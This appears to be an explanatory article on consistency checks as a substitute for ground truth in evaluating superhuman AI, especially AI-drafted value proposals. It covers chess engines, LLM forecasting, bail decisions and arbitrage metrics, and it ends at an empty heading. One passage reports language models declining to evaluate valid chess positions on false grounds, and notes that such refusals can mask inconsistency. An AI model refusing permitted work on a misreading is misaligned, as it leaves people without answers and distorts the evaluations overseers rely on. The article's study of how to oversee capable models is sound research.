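# Consistency Checks as a Substitute for Ground Truth in Judging Superhuman Value Proposals

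## Why proposed values have no answer key, and what a consistency check is

A consistency check compares a system's answers to related questions with one another, instead of with known correct answers. Software engineers have used such checks since the late 1990s on programs whose output nobody can verify directly. AI safety researchers have borrowed the idea for AI systems that are, or may become, more capable than the people who review them.

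Reviewers would probably need consistency checks most when judging values. An AI system may one day put forward a value proposal, which is a set of principles (general rules), priorities, or verdicts (judgments on particular cases) for people to adopt. The people who have to accept or reject it will have no ground truth, meaning no correct answer to compare it with.

The idea of getting values from an AI system grew out of distrust of writing them in by hand. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) argued against programming in a short list of moral principles, because the designers might get the list wrong and the AI would give no weight to anything they left out. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", and to act where those extrapolated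 wishes agree. The general approach is called indirect normativity, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to it, and considered having a separate question-answering AI describe in advance what the acting system would do, so that people could review the plan. In more modest designs, the AI only drafts changes to existing laws and norms, and a human body votes on them.

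An invented case of the modest sort is enough to show the difficulty. A government asks an AI system to draft a charter for its public health budget, which will settle what gets funded when there isn't money for everything. The draft has three principles:

1. Every life-year (each year of life that a treatment adds) counts equally.
2. The worst-off have priority.
3. Disability is never a reason to refuse anyone treatment.

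The proposal comes with several hundred verdicts of the form "fund this drug before that operation". All three principles sound reasonable, and the minister has to decide whether to sign.

### Why nobody can mark the charter

If the drafting system is much better than its reviewers at medicine, economics and moral argument, a reviewer who thinks a verdict is wrong may have missed something. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people are "necessarily poor proxies for ground truth" for any model that outperforms them.

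Reviewers also disagree with each other, and greater competence may not resolve that. A health economist and a disability-rights lawyer can grade the same verdict differently even when both are careful and well informed. Fluri and colleagues note this problem in legal decisions, where people may disagree about the right outcome once fairness matters as well as accuracy.

Yudkowsky recognized that a human reviewer might be able to contribute little. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the future the AI intended to bring about and answer only yes or no. He then imagined the judge seeing a future in which infants, given what their own minds would want, never grow into human adults. Their parents are weeping, and the philosophical justifications are sophisticated. He asked whether the judge should shut the system down. Yudkowsky thought this future unlikely, but conceded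 that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get them all right.

Waiting doesn't show whether proposed values are right either. An election forecast can be checked against the result, and a chess engine wins or loses the game. Ten years after the minister signs the charter, statisticians could count the deaths and life-years under it, but that wouldn't settle the original disagreement, which was about whether those were the right things to count. The approval of later generations is weak evidence, since they will have grown up under the charter and may like it for that reason. The present generation's disapproval is also weak evidence, because people can recoil from moral progress. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 inspecting the America of 2000 and suggests that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Giving them a veto would have blocked moral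 progress as well as moral error.

In mathematics, by contrast, a proof-checking program can verify every step of an AI system's proof, even if no human could have found the proof.

Yudkowsky's safety rule was to trust nothing, including moral principles, until one has seen it work better than oneself. The rule is sensible, but it leaves open how anyone would see that a proposed value works better.

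### Testing programs without an answer key

Software testers encountered a version of this problem decades ago. To test a program, they need a test oracle, a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to 1978. It treats ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and accepts that nobody can know it outside trivial cases. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a program's expected output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. A value proposal has at least the first two problems.

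The relevant remedy is metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can tell by looking whether a route is the shortest, though it is easy to confirm that each link on it exists. But a tester can have the program find the return route. If every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance must be the same both ways, whatever it is. A tester can also pick a point in the middle of the reported route, run the program on each half separately, and check that the two distances add up to the whole. Chen and colleagues planted a fault in such a program, and it reported a distance of 34 between two points, which looks plausible by itself. Comparing that figure with the return distance and with the sum of the two halves exposed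 the fault.

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives an even simpler case. A program that squares numbers must return the same result for a number and its negative, and a tester can check this without working out any squares. The method saves labour because someone has to state the relation only once, and a computer can then generate millions of tests from it. Terragni lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used it.

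### The general form of a check

Fluri and colleagues brought the method to AI systems whose correct answers lie beyond human knowledge, and tried it on chess, forecasting and legal decisions. They write a check as a pair of relations, *P* and *Q*. If the questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ stand in relation *P*, then their true answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ must stand in relation *Q*:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow Q(y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

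In the route example, *P* is "the second question swaps the start and the end of the first", and *Q* is "the two distances are equal". People need to be able to verify *P* and *Q*, but they don't need to know any of the *y*'s.

If *P* holds of the questions but *Q* fails of the system's answers, at least one answer is wrong, because *Q* would hold if they were all correct. The reviewer can't tell from this which answers are wrong. If the program reports a distance of 34 in one direction and 31 in the other, the right distance might be 34, 31 or neither.

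This reasoning assumes that true answers exist, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption is harmless for a chess position, but many philosophers reject it for moral questions. Even if they are right, the check still has some use. A charter that directs a hospital both to fund a drug and not to fund it is useless as a guide, whether or not there are moral facts. A failed check would then reveal a defect in the proposal rather than a mistake about moral truth, and the minister would still have reason to send it back.

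### Soundness, coverage and the value of a pass

Two properties decide how much a check is worth. A check is sound if every violation it reports is a real error. Its coverage is the share of real errors that it finds. *GenMorph* (2023), a paper on generating such relations automatically, describes a good one in just these terms: no false alarms, and few missed faults. Fluri and colleagues call coverage "completeness", and mostly choose rules that favour soundness, accepting that they will find fewer errors. (Readers who go to the testing literature should watch the vocabulary. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound when everything it *accepts* is correct, which is close to the reverse.)

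A single violation of a sound check proves that something is wrong, but passing the check proves very little. For example, a program that returns 7 for every input always passes the squaring check, because it gives the same answer for a number and its negative.

Adding more checks catches more errors, but not all of them. A route program that adds five kilometres to every distance passes Chen and colleagues' first test, because the way back comes out the same length as the way there. It fails the second, because two halves with five extra kilometres each add up to more than a whole with five extra. But a program that doubles every distance passes both tests, even though every distance it gives is wrong. Similarly, a value system can be coherent throughout even if it was mistaken from the start.

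Chen and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in an older technique, the program checkers of the computer scientist Manuel Blum. When a checker rejects an output, the output is definitely incorrect, but acceptance does not guarantee that the output is correct. Fluri and colleagues add that it is hard to prove a model consistent for most properties, while a single counterexample proves it inconsistent.

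All of this depends on the rule "if *P*, then *Q*" being true, and sometimes it isn't. Chen and colleagues point out that the return-trip test doesn't work on a network with one-way links. A tester who forgot about those links would report a fault in a working program. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) is about telling real faults from such false alarms, since a violation makes a fault likely but may instead mean that the relation did not apply to the input.

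These false alarms are common in ordinary language. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) measured their frequency in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, using tasks that already had correct labels so that they could compare what the checks caught with the models' actual errors. They ran about 560,000 tests on three language models from 2023 and 2024, with 36 relations such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer". Around 18% of the tests ended in a violation. The researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real errors. Most of the false alarms came from faults in the rewriting step. For example, one automatic misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, so a different answer would not be a model error.

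The coverage figures are more worrying for anyone who wants to treat a pass as evidence that an answer is right. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the check passed. In about 10%, the original answer was wrong and the check reported a violation. The checks therefore flagged only a little over a quarter of the wrong answers. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the model often getting the altered question wrong in a similar way. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the check still reported a violation. Some of these will be false alarms, but others are errors in the answer to the altered question, which grading only the original answer would have missed.

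Newer models would produce different numbers, but it isn't clear that they would produce better coverage. A more capable model may contradict itself less because it is right more often or because it repeats its mistakes more consistently, and a low violation rate doesn't show which.

### Four ways to check the charter

Reviewers can check the health-budget charter in four ways. They can look for contradictions, cases in which two principles, or a principle and a verdict, cannot both be right. They can give the system the same case in different words, describing a programme first by the patients it saves and then by the patients it fails to save, and see whether the verdict stays the same. They can compare matched cases, which differ in one stated respect, such as whether the patient uses a wheelchair, and see whether the verdict changes when it should and only then. And they can compare the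 charter with considered human judgments, the ones people still hold after thinking them over, and ask whether principles and judgments could be revised in light of each other until they fit, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

The last of these stretches the definition a little because it uses people's answers as well as the system's. The human judgments still don't serve as an answer key, since the reviewers may revise them too.

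The four checks also differ in how much they assume. A search for contradictions is a formal check, which looks only at relations among the answers and assumes nothing about what is good. Rewording assumes little more, only that two descriptions fit the same case. Matched cases usually require a moral assumption. Suppose a reviewer gives the system two patients who differ only in age, 30 and 70, and expects the same verdict on an operation that would cure either of them, but the system funds the younger patient first. The reviewer's rule assumes that age is irrelevant, and the charter's first principle gives a reason to think otherwise, because the operation will probably add more life-years at 30. A check like this can go wrong when its assumption is false, as the return-trip test does on one-way streets. When the system knows more than the reviewer, the reviewer may be the one who has missed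 a relevant difference.

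## How superhuman models have been tested for consistency

Fluri and colleagues applied consistency checks to models in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. They started with chess because machines already play it far better than any human. The models they tested in the other two areas were not superhuman, but the right answers were still unavailable because the forecast events lay in the future and people disagree about the legal cases. The models failed some of the checks in all three areas.

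### Four rules for a chess engine

The main chess test used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. For any position, Leela estimates the result if both sides play as well as possible, on a scale from −1 (the player to move loses) to 1 (the player to move wins), with 0 for a draw. It makes this estimate by searching through possible continuations, and each position it examines counts as one node. Most of the tests allowed 400 nodes per evaluation, which Fluri and colleagues considered enough for superhuman play.

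No human can say whether 0.31 is the right number for a complicated middle game. But the rules of chess determine how certain pairs of positions must compare, and a beginner can follow the reasoning:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it changes nothing, so the evaluations before and after a forced move should agree.
- If the engine plays the move it recommends, its evaluation should stay about the same, because it had already assumed best play.
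- If White and Black swap positions and the turn passes with them, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. (Pawns spoil this because they move in only one direction.)

Fluri and colleagues tested the first three rules on 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions with many pieces rarely occur in such games, so for the fourth rule they generated 200,000 artificial ones. The table gives the share of positions in which Leela's evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

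| Rule | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Most of the disagreements are small, and large ones are rare. The top row is high partly because it records the largest difference across several versions of each board. About 180 of the 200,000 pawnless positions had a gap above 0.5, and in the worst printed examples, rotating or mirroring the board changed a player's winning chances by up to 69%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because White could then force mate.

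Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine. One evaluates positions with a neural network and the other with features that human experts designed. The researchers adjusted how far each version searched until it scored about evenly against Leela. When positions were mirrored, the neural version's evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions and the handcrafted version's in 1.4%, so two programs of roughly equal playing strength can differ more than threefold in consistency. The most likely reason is that the handcrafted version had to search about fifty times as many nodes to play at that level.

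### Whether a failed chess check is an error

Some researchers dispute that such violations reveal faults. In 2025 Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated a study by Manuel Méndez and colleagues that had found many violations in Stockfish. They reproduced the violations at the original search depth of ten half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). Searching to 20 half-moves didn't help on the original mix of positions, many of them random, and mirroring violations increased. But on positions from real games, the deeper search made violations much rarer. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, each searched for up to 15 minutes, every position had a depth beyond which the evaluations agreed.

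Martin and colleagues also traced the cause to the order in which Stockfish examines legal moves, which changes when the board is rotated or mirrored. In a shallow search, this order influences which branches the program explores. When the researchers forced the same order on both boards, about 95% of the differences at depth ten on random positions vanished. At depth 20, this completely removed only about a tenth of the differences, though many of the rest became small. The researchers call the behaviour "not a bug, but a feature", since fixing it would slow the engine down without making it play better.

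This is a good defence of Stockfish as a chess player, but not of its individual evaluations, because two different numbers for equivalent positions can't both be right. It also suggests that when an AI system contradicts itself about values, the reviewer could let it work on both questions for longer and then ask again. A contradiction that disappears probably came from too little thinking time, while one that remains is more likely to be a flaw in the proposal itself.

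### Rare errors need directed search

More search also made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Fluri and colleagues increased its search eightfold, from 400 nodes to 3,200, and repeated the recommended-move check. The share of positions with gaps above 0.05 fell by two thirds, from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share with gaps above 0.25 fell by about 85%, from 0.2% to 0.03%.

Random sampling can easily miss errors this rare. Suppose the health-budget charter from the previous section contradicts itself on one in every 10,000 pairs of equivalent cases. A reviewer who checks 500 random pairs has about a 5% chance of finding at least one contradiction, and would need to check about 30,000 pairs to have a 95% chance.

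The alternative is adversarial search, which looks for failures deliberately. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It started with 1,000 random pawnless boards and scored each one by how much Leela's evaluation changed after a 180-degree rotation. The algorithm kept the boards with the largest changes, swapped pieces between pairs of them, and altered each one slightly. It repeated this for up to 20 generations before starting again with new boards. It needed no access to Leela's inner workings.

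In tests of Leela at 1,600 nodes, with 50,000 boards for each method, random search found gaps above 0.75 in 0.01% of boards. The genetic algorithm found them in 0.09%, and two further runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. But it found gaps above 0.05 in only 8.9% of boards, compared with 15.0% for random search, so a tester who counted every violation equally would have judged it the worse method.

A search that uses the model's internals may find even more inconsistencies. Fluri and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. The model takes a case as a list of facts and gives each fact a weight. Its predictions matched the court's decisions in about 82% of test cases. The researchers reworded one fact in each of 500 cases, changing "second-hand car" to "used automobile", for example. Rewording a random fact rarely flipped the prediction,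 and did so only when the model's original probability of a violation was close to 50%. Rewording the fact with the greatest weight flipped the prediction in half of the cases where the model had originally predicted no violation, and in 7% of the cases where it had predicted one.

The same model therefore looks stable or erratic depending on which sentence the tester rewords. Reviewers of a value proposal would also have to choose which sentences to reword, and they could use either kind of directed search. If the system gives each case a priority score, a program can alter details of two supposedly equivalent cases and keep the changes that widen the gap between their scores. If the system answers only "fund" or "don't fund", the program gets much less information, because it can detect an effect only when a verdict changes. Reviewers who can reach the system only through a chat window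 can't look up which facts most affect its answers.

### Forecasts that break the rules of probability

To test forecasting, Fluri and colleagues wrote 380 questions in 1,220 variants and gave them to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They used four consistency checks, each with violations scored from 0 to 1.

The negation check asks for the probability of an event and, separately, for the probability that it won't happen. The two must add up to 1, so the violation is

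$$|P(A) + P(\text{not } A) - 1|$$

In the paraphrase check, the model answers one question in four wordings, and the violation is the difference between its highest and lowest answers. The monotonicity check uses quantities that can move in only one direction. For example, the men's 100-metre record can't get slower, so forecasts of it for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 should never rise. The violation is $(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ measures how well the order of the forecasts matches the required order (1 for a perfect match, −1 for a complete reversal).

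The last check uses Bayes' rule, which links the probabilities of two events to their conditional probabilities. One example asked how likely the Republicans were to win the 2024 US presidential election, how likely they were to win the popular vote, and how likely each was given the other. There are two ways to calculate the probability that both happen, and they must agree. The violation is the square root of the gap between them:

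$$\sqrt{|P(A \mid B)\,P(B) - P(B \mid A)\,P(A)|}$$

Fluri and colleagues counted any violation above 0.2 as strong. The mean violation is in brackets.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% (0.34) | 10.9% (0.10) |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% (0.21) | 12.5% (0.13) |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% (0.23) | 16.0% (0.11) |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% (0.28) | 58.8% (0.25) |

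Chance explains only a little of this inconsistency. When GPT-3.5-turbo answered the identical question four times, about 6% of the tests showed a strong violation, compared with about 30% when it answered four different wordings of the question.

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues take this to suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing failures after models learn to pass simple ones. They may be right, but the table exaggerates the contrast. The Bayes' rule check scores a violation as the square root of the gap between the two calculations, so a gap of only 0.04 counts as strong, while the negation check requires a gap of 0.2. GPT-4's mean violation of 0.25 corresponds to a gap of about six percentage points, which many human forecasters would be content with.

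Many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst failures on the negation check came from overlooking the word "not", or from working out the right probability and then reporting the one for the opposite event. The check correctly detected these errors, but they came from misreading the question, so the model's beliefs about the future may have been no more contradictory than GPT-4's.

### Newer language models

These figures are now history. More recent tests give a mixed picture, and much seems to depend on how the tester asks.

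*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, equipped with a web search tool, on nearly 1,600 questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, all released between May and July 2026. Another model wrote related questions for each one, and GPT-5.1 answered every question separately. Its probabilities for an event and its negation should have added up to 1, but the typical gap was about 0.22 (a mean squared gap of 0.047). When exactly one of several alternatives had to happen, the probabilities should also have added up to 1, but the typical gap was about 0.47. Faulty questions probably don't explain this, since the researchers checked 150 groups of related questions by hand and found no mistakes.

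GPT-5.1, a capable model with access to the news, didn't produce forecasts that were consistent with each other when it answered one question at a time. This doesn't show that models got worse after GPT-4, whose mean gap on negation was 0.10. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, the questions were different, and GPT-5.1 ran a new search each time, so it could find different news articles for a question and its opposite. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

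Systems built from several models can also be inconsistent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) records probabilities of 0.83, 0.26 and 0.24 for the three possible outcomes, by party, of the 2026 race for governor of New York. Each probability may be defensible on its own, but together they are inconsistent because they add up to about 1.33 instead of 1.

By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple checks. One covers outcomes that exclude each other. The other covers outcomes where one implies another, so that Bitcoin can't be more likely to be above $220,000 than above $200,000. The outcomes in each check belong to one event, such as the price of Bitcoin at the end of 2026, which may make it easier for a model to keep their probabilities consistent.

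In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) test this difference by asking a model related forecasting questions both in separate chats and together in one chat. They describe the single chat as the weaker test. In their wider experiments on how models revise probabilities as evidence arrives, models generally violated Bayes' rule but improved drastically when they could reason at length and run code. For the charter, the stricter method is to request each verdict in a new session, where the system can't look back at its earlier answers and match them.

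Language models did much worse than the engines on the chess tests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chess positions written as text. Five of the six answered without a reasoning step. Hu and colleagues counted two evaluations as consistent if they differed by no more than 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. Under the 180-degree rotation, no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of 500 pairs. On three easier transformations, the models were inconsistent on 13.0% to 40.9% of the pairs to which they gave ordinary scores.

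Much of the trouble began with misreading the input, as it did with GPT-3.5-turbo and the word "not". The models declined to evaluate rotated positions 1,367 times, nearly always on the grounds that the position was illegal. In 818 of those answers, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, though every position had exactly one king of each colour.

Those refusals nearly made the comparison misleading. GPT-5.1 had the worst average gap on rotation because it gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 of the 500 pairs, while DeepSeek Chat did so in only 32. The average excluded all other pairs. Reviewers of a value proposal should expect the same problem. A system that declines awkward cases, or answers them with "it depends", will have few recorded contradictions, so its refusals should be counted separately.

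### A worse record cannot help

The bail experiment is the closest of the three to a test of values. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each should get bail. Each prompt listed the suspect's sex, age, current charge and criminal history, and the model could answer yes, no or undecided. The researchers then made ten variants of each case, five with a worse record and five with a better one, by changing the seriousness of the charge or the number of earlier offences.

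Researchers can use this test without knowing who deserves bail. It relies on a partial ordering, a ranking that covers some pairs of cases and leaves the rest open. For example, if a 40-year-old with three convictions doesn't get bail, he shouldn't get it with four. The ordering doesn't determine whether he should go free with three convictions, or how he compares with a 20-year-old who has one.

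The model's answer moved in the wrong direction for 78 of the 1,560 suspects, or 5%. The paper's main text describes all 78 as refusals that became approvals on a worse record, but its appendix shows that most were moves into or out of "undecided". Only three suspects went from refusal to approval when their record got worse, and seven went from approval to refusal when it got better. When the researchers allowed more randomness in the model's answers and took the median of several, the total fell from 78 to 21, including one full reversal in each direction.

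Even three is too many for a court, and no reviewer could have found them by reading the decisions one at a time, because each refusal or grant might look reasonable by itself.

The low total does not prove that the model has good judgment, though. Fluri and colleagues suggest that it did well here because each case consisted of only a few facts, so simple rules were enough to keep its answers consistent. They add in their safety notes that a model can be robustly consistent and still unsafe.

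Partial orderings suit value proposals because people can often agree on how two cases compare even when they can't agree on what to decide in either one. If a drug becomes cheaper and nothing else changes, the charter shouldn't stop funding it. That rule is hard to dispute, but some rules that sound just as safe are easier to challenge. For example, the rule that a patient who becomes sicker should not lose priority follows from the charter's second principle, which favours the worst-off. It may conflict with the first principle, which counts life-years, because a sicker patient may gain fewer of them from treatment.

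Earlier researchers had used the same records to ask whether a suspect would reoffend. Fluri and colleagues deliberately asked about bail instead, because an additional crime might, past some point, make a person less likely to reoffend. That seems improbable, but if it happened, an ordering that assumes more crimes never lower the risk of reoffending would be false. Granting bail because of an additional crime, they argue, is "definitely unfair and illogical". The ordering in the bail test therefore rests on a moral judgment about fairness.

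Even in chess, some orderings have exceptions. One relation that Martin and colleagues re-tested is that replacing a piece with a better one, such as a rook with a queen, can't make a position worse. They found very few violations, but the relation isn't strictly true. Players occasionally promote a pawn to a rook because a queen would leave the opponent with no legal move, and the game would be a draw.

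### Equivalent positions and equivalent cases

Fluri and colleagues used software to produce many of the paraphrases in their checks and inspected them by hand, but they acknowledge that some pairs may still describe slightly different events. False alarms from such pairs will make up a growing share of the violations as models improve and make fewer real errors, unless the paraphrases improve too.

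Consistency checks also have difficulty with predictions that change what they predict. A public forecast that a bank will fail, for example, can start the panic that brings it down. The checks involve asking a model related questions in parallel, as though its answers had no effect on the world, and Fluri and colleagues say that their method doesn't handle cases where they do. Forecasts about a value proposal could easily have such an effect. If the drafting system tells the minister that the public will accept the charter, and the minister announces this, public opinion may shift. Several different forecasts might then each come true if announced, so two different answers need not mean that either was mistaken.

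Consistency checks transfer least well from chess to values when someone has to decide which cases are equivalent. In chess, equivalence can follow from the rules: if a position has no pawns or castling rights, every legal move has an exact counterpart on the rotated board, so the two positions provably have the same value. But in 223 of the 500 rotation pairs that Hu and colleagues used, the original position had castling rights and the rotated one didn't, so they had to use Stockfish to confirm that the two were close enough in value.

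Moral cases have no such rulebook, so reviewers must rely on their own judgment, as with the patients aged 30 and 70, or on the charter. Suppose two patients need the same liver transplant and would gain the same number of years from it, but one damaged her liver by drinking. The charter's three principles never mention personal responsibility, so a reviewer could object if the system ranked the drinker lower. The lower ranking would show that the system had departed from its own principles, but not whether those principles should have mentioned responsibility.

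## Whether consistent forecasters are accurate forecasters

Forecasting lets researchers test consistency checks against known outcomes, such as who won an election. No such record exists for whether a charter has the right principles. Researchers score models' forecasts for consistency without using the outcomes, then use the outcomes to check whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. Usually they were, though the strength of the link varies a lot from one check to another.

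### What a contradiction costs a bettor

The mathematics goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 treated probabilities as prices for bets. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and, asked separately, a 60% chance of not winning, and will trade at those prices. A bettor sells the forecaster one ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the candidate wins, and another for 60 cents that pays $1 if the candidate doesn't. The bettor collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens, so the forecaster always loses 10 cents. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book.

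De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities obeys the probability axioms if and only if there is no Dutch book against it, meaning no combination of bets at those probabilities that guarantees a profit. The axioms require that no probability is below 0, that a certain event has probability 1, and that if two events can't both happen, the chance of one or the other is the sum of their chances. As Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, this gives testers a complete check. They can search every combination of bets at the model's stated prices, and if none guarantees a profit, no other test of the same answers can show them to be inconsistent. The search needs only the answers and the logical relations between the questions. Statisticians call probabilities that pass "coherent", meaning only that they are consistent, whereas coherence in moral philosophy also requires beliefs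 to support one another.

A forecaster can lose a bet to a clever opponent without being wrong about the world. To relate such losses to accuracy, researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

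Consistency has a proven link to this kind of score. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) explain in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* that for any inconsistent set of estimates, some consistent set is more accurate whatever happens. In the election example, moving the two forecasts from 50% and 60% to 45% and 55% lowers the average Brier score by 0.0025 whether the candidate wins or loses.

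This guarantee compares a forecaster only with a repaired version of itself, so it doesn't imply that a consistent forecaster is better than an inconsistent rival. Someone who gives the candidate a 99% chance of winning and a 1% chance of not winning is perfectly consistent, but will get a very poor score of 0.98 if she loses. Experiments are needed to find out whether consistent forecasters tend to be accurate.

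### The arbitrage metric

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran the experiment on language models. They measured how inconsistent a set of forecasts is by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. They imagined a market whose prices move as people trade, because a trader facing fixed prices could repeat the same profitable trade and make unlimited money. A trader who moves an event's price from $p$ to $p'$ earns $\log(p'/p)$ if the event happens and $\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$ if it doesn't. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by choosing the new prices.

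For an event with stated probability $a$ and its negation with stated probability $b$, the metric has an exact formula:

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

If $a$ and $b$ add up to 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the profit is zero. For 0.5 and 0.6 it gives

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{0.20}+\sqrt{0.30}\right) = -2\log(0.9949) \approx 0.01$$

The trader earns this by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. Paleka and colleagues used 0.01 as their threshold, so any pair of answers at least as bad as this one fails.

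Fluri and colleagues had scored negation by the gap between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. By that measure, answers of 0.89 and 0.01 are as bad as 0.5 and 0.6, since both pairs miss by 0.1. The arbitrage metric gives the first pair 0.057, more than five times the second pair's score. This seems right, because 0.89 means odds of about 8 to 1, while 0.01 for the negation implies odds of 99 to 1 for the same event. The metric also puts every check in the same unit, so researchers can average across checks.

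### Ten checks, two sets of questions

Paleka and colleagues used ten checks, each linking two to four questions. The simplest were negation and paraphrase. Others tested conditional probabilities by checking whether the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A equalled the chance of both.

One set had 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and the other had 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after every model's training data ended. The forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1, some tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left out any forecaster that scored worse than 0.25, since including them would have made the correlation look stronger than it was. That left 14 forecasters on the first set and 12 on the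 second.

The table shows how closely inconsistency correlated with a bad Brier score. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and a negative number means the less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The "statistical" columns use a second metric, which measures how far the answers stray from those of a consistent forecaster with some random error.

| Check | Forecasting sites, arbitrage | Forecasting sites, statistical | News, arbitrage | News, statistical |
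|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Chain of conditional probabilities | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The conditional-probability checks did well everywhere. Negation, the most obvious check of all, was useless on the news questions.

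One likely reason is that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. But that forecaster fails the conditional-probability check, because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Passing that check with varied answers requires some idea of how events are related, which also helps make forecasts accurate.

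These correlations are uncertain. With 12 forecasters, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 in magnitude to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The −0.36 for negation and the 0.49 for all ten checks do not pass. The 0.92 passes easily, but it is the best of many results.

Paleka and colleagues give two caveats. They tested few forecasters, so the pattern may not hold for future ones. Better models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so general ability could explain part of the correlation. As a rough comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions, a little below the consistency figures for all ten checks. Consistency therefore seems to provide some information that an exam score doesn't, though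 probably not much. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

### Questions that resolve in 2028

Consistency is a practical measure because it can be scored immediately, so Paleka and colleagues also published a benchmark of 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. The one forecaster they ran on it, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional-probability checks, but only 7% of the checks where one event implies another.

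Other researchers have since used the benchmark to measure how training for accuracy affects consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to forecast, with rewards based on how events turned out and none for consistency. Its forecasts became more accurate on test questions, and its average arbitrage violation on the 2028 benchmark fell by 15%. This is better evidence of a link than a comparison between models, since the same model improved on both. But negation again went against the pattern, with violations of that check rising by 46%.

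### Consistency varies more than accuracy

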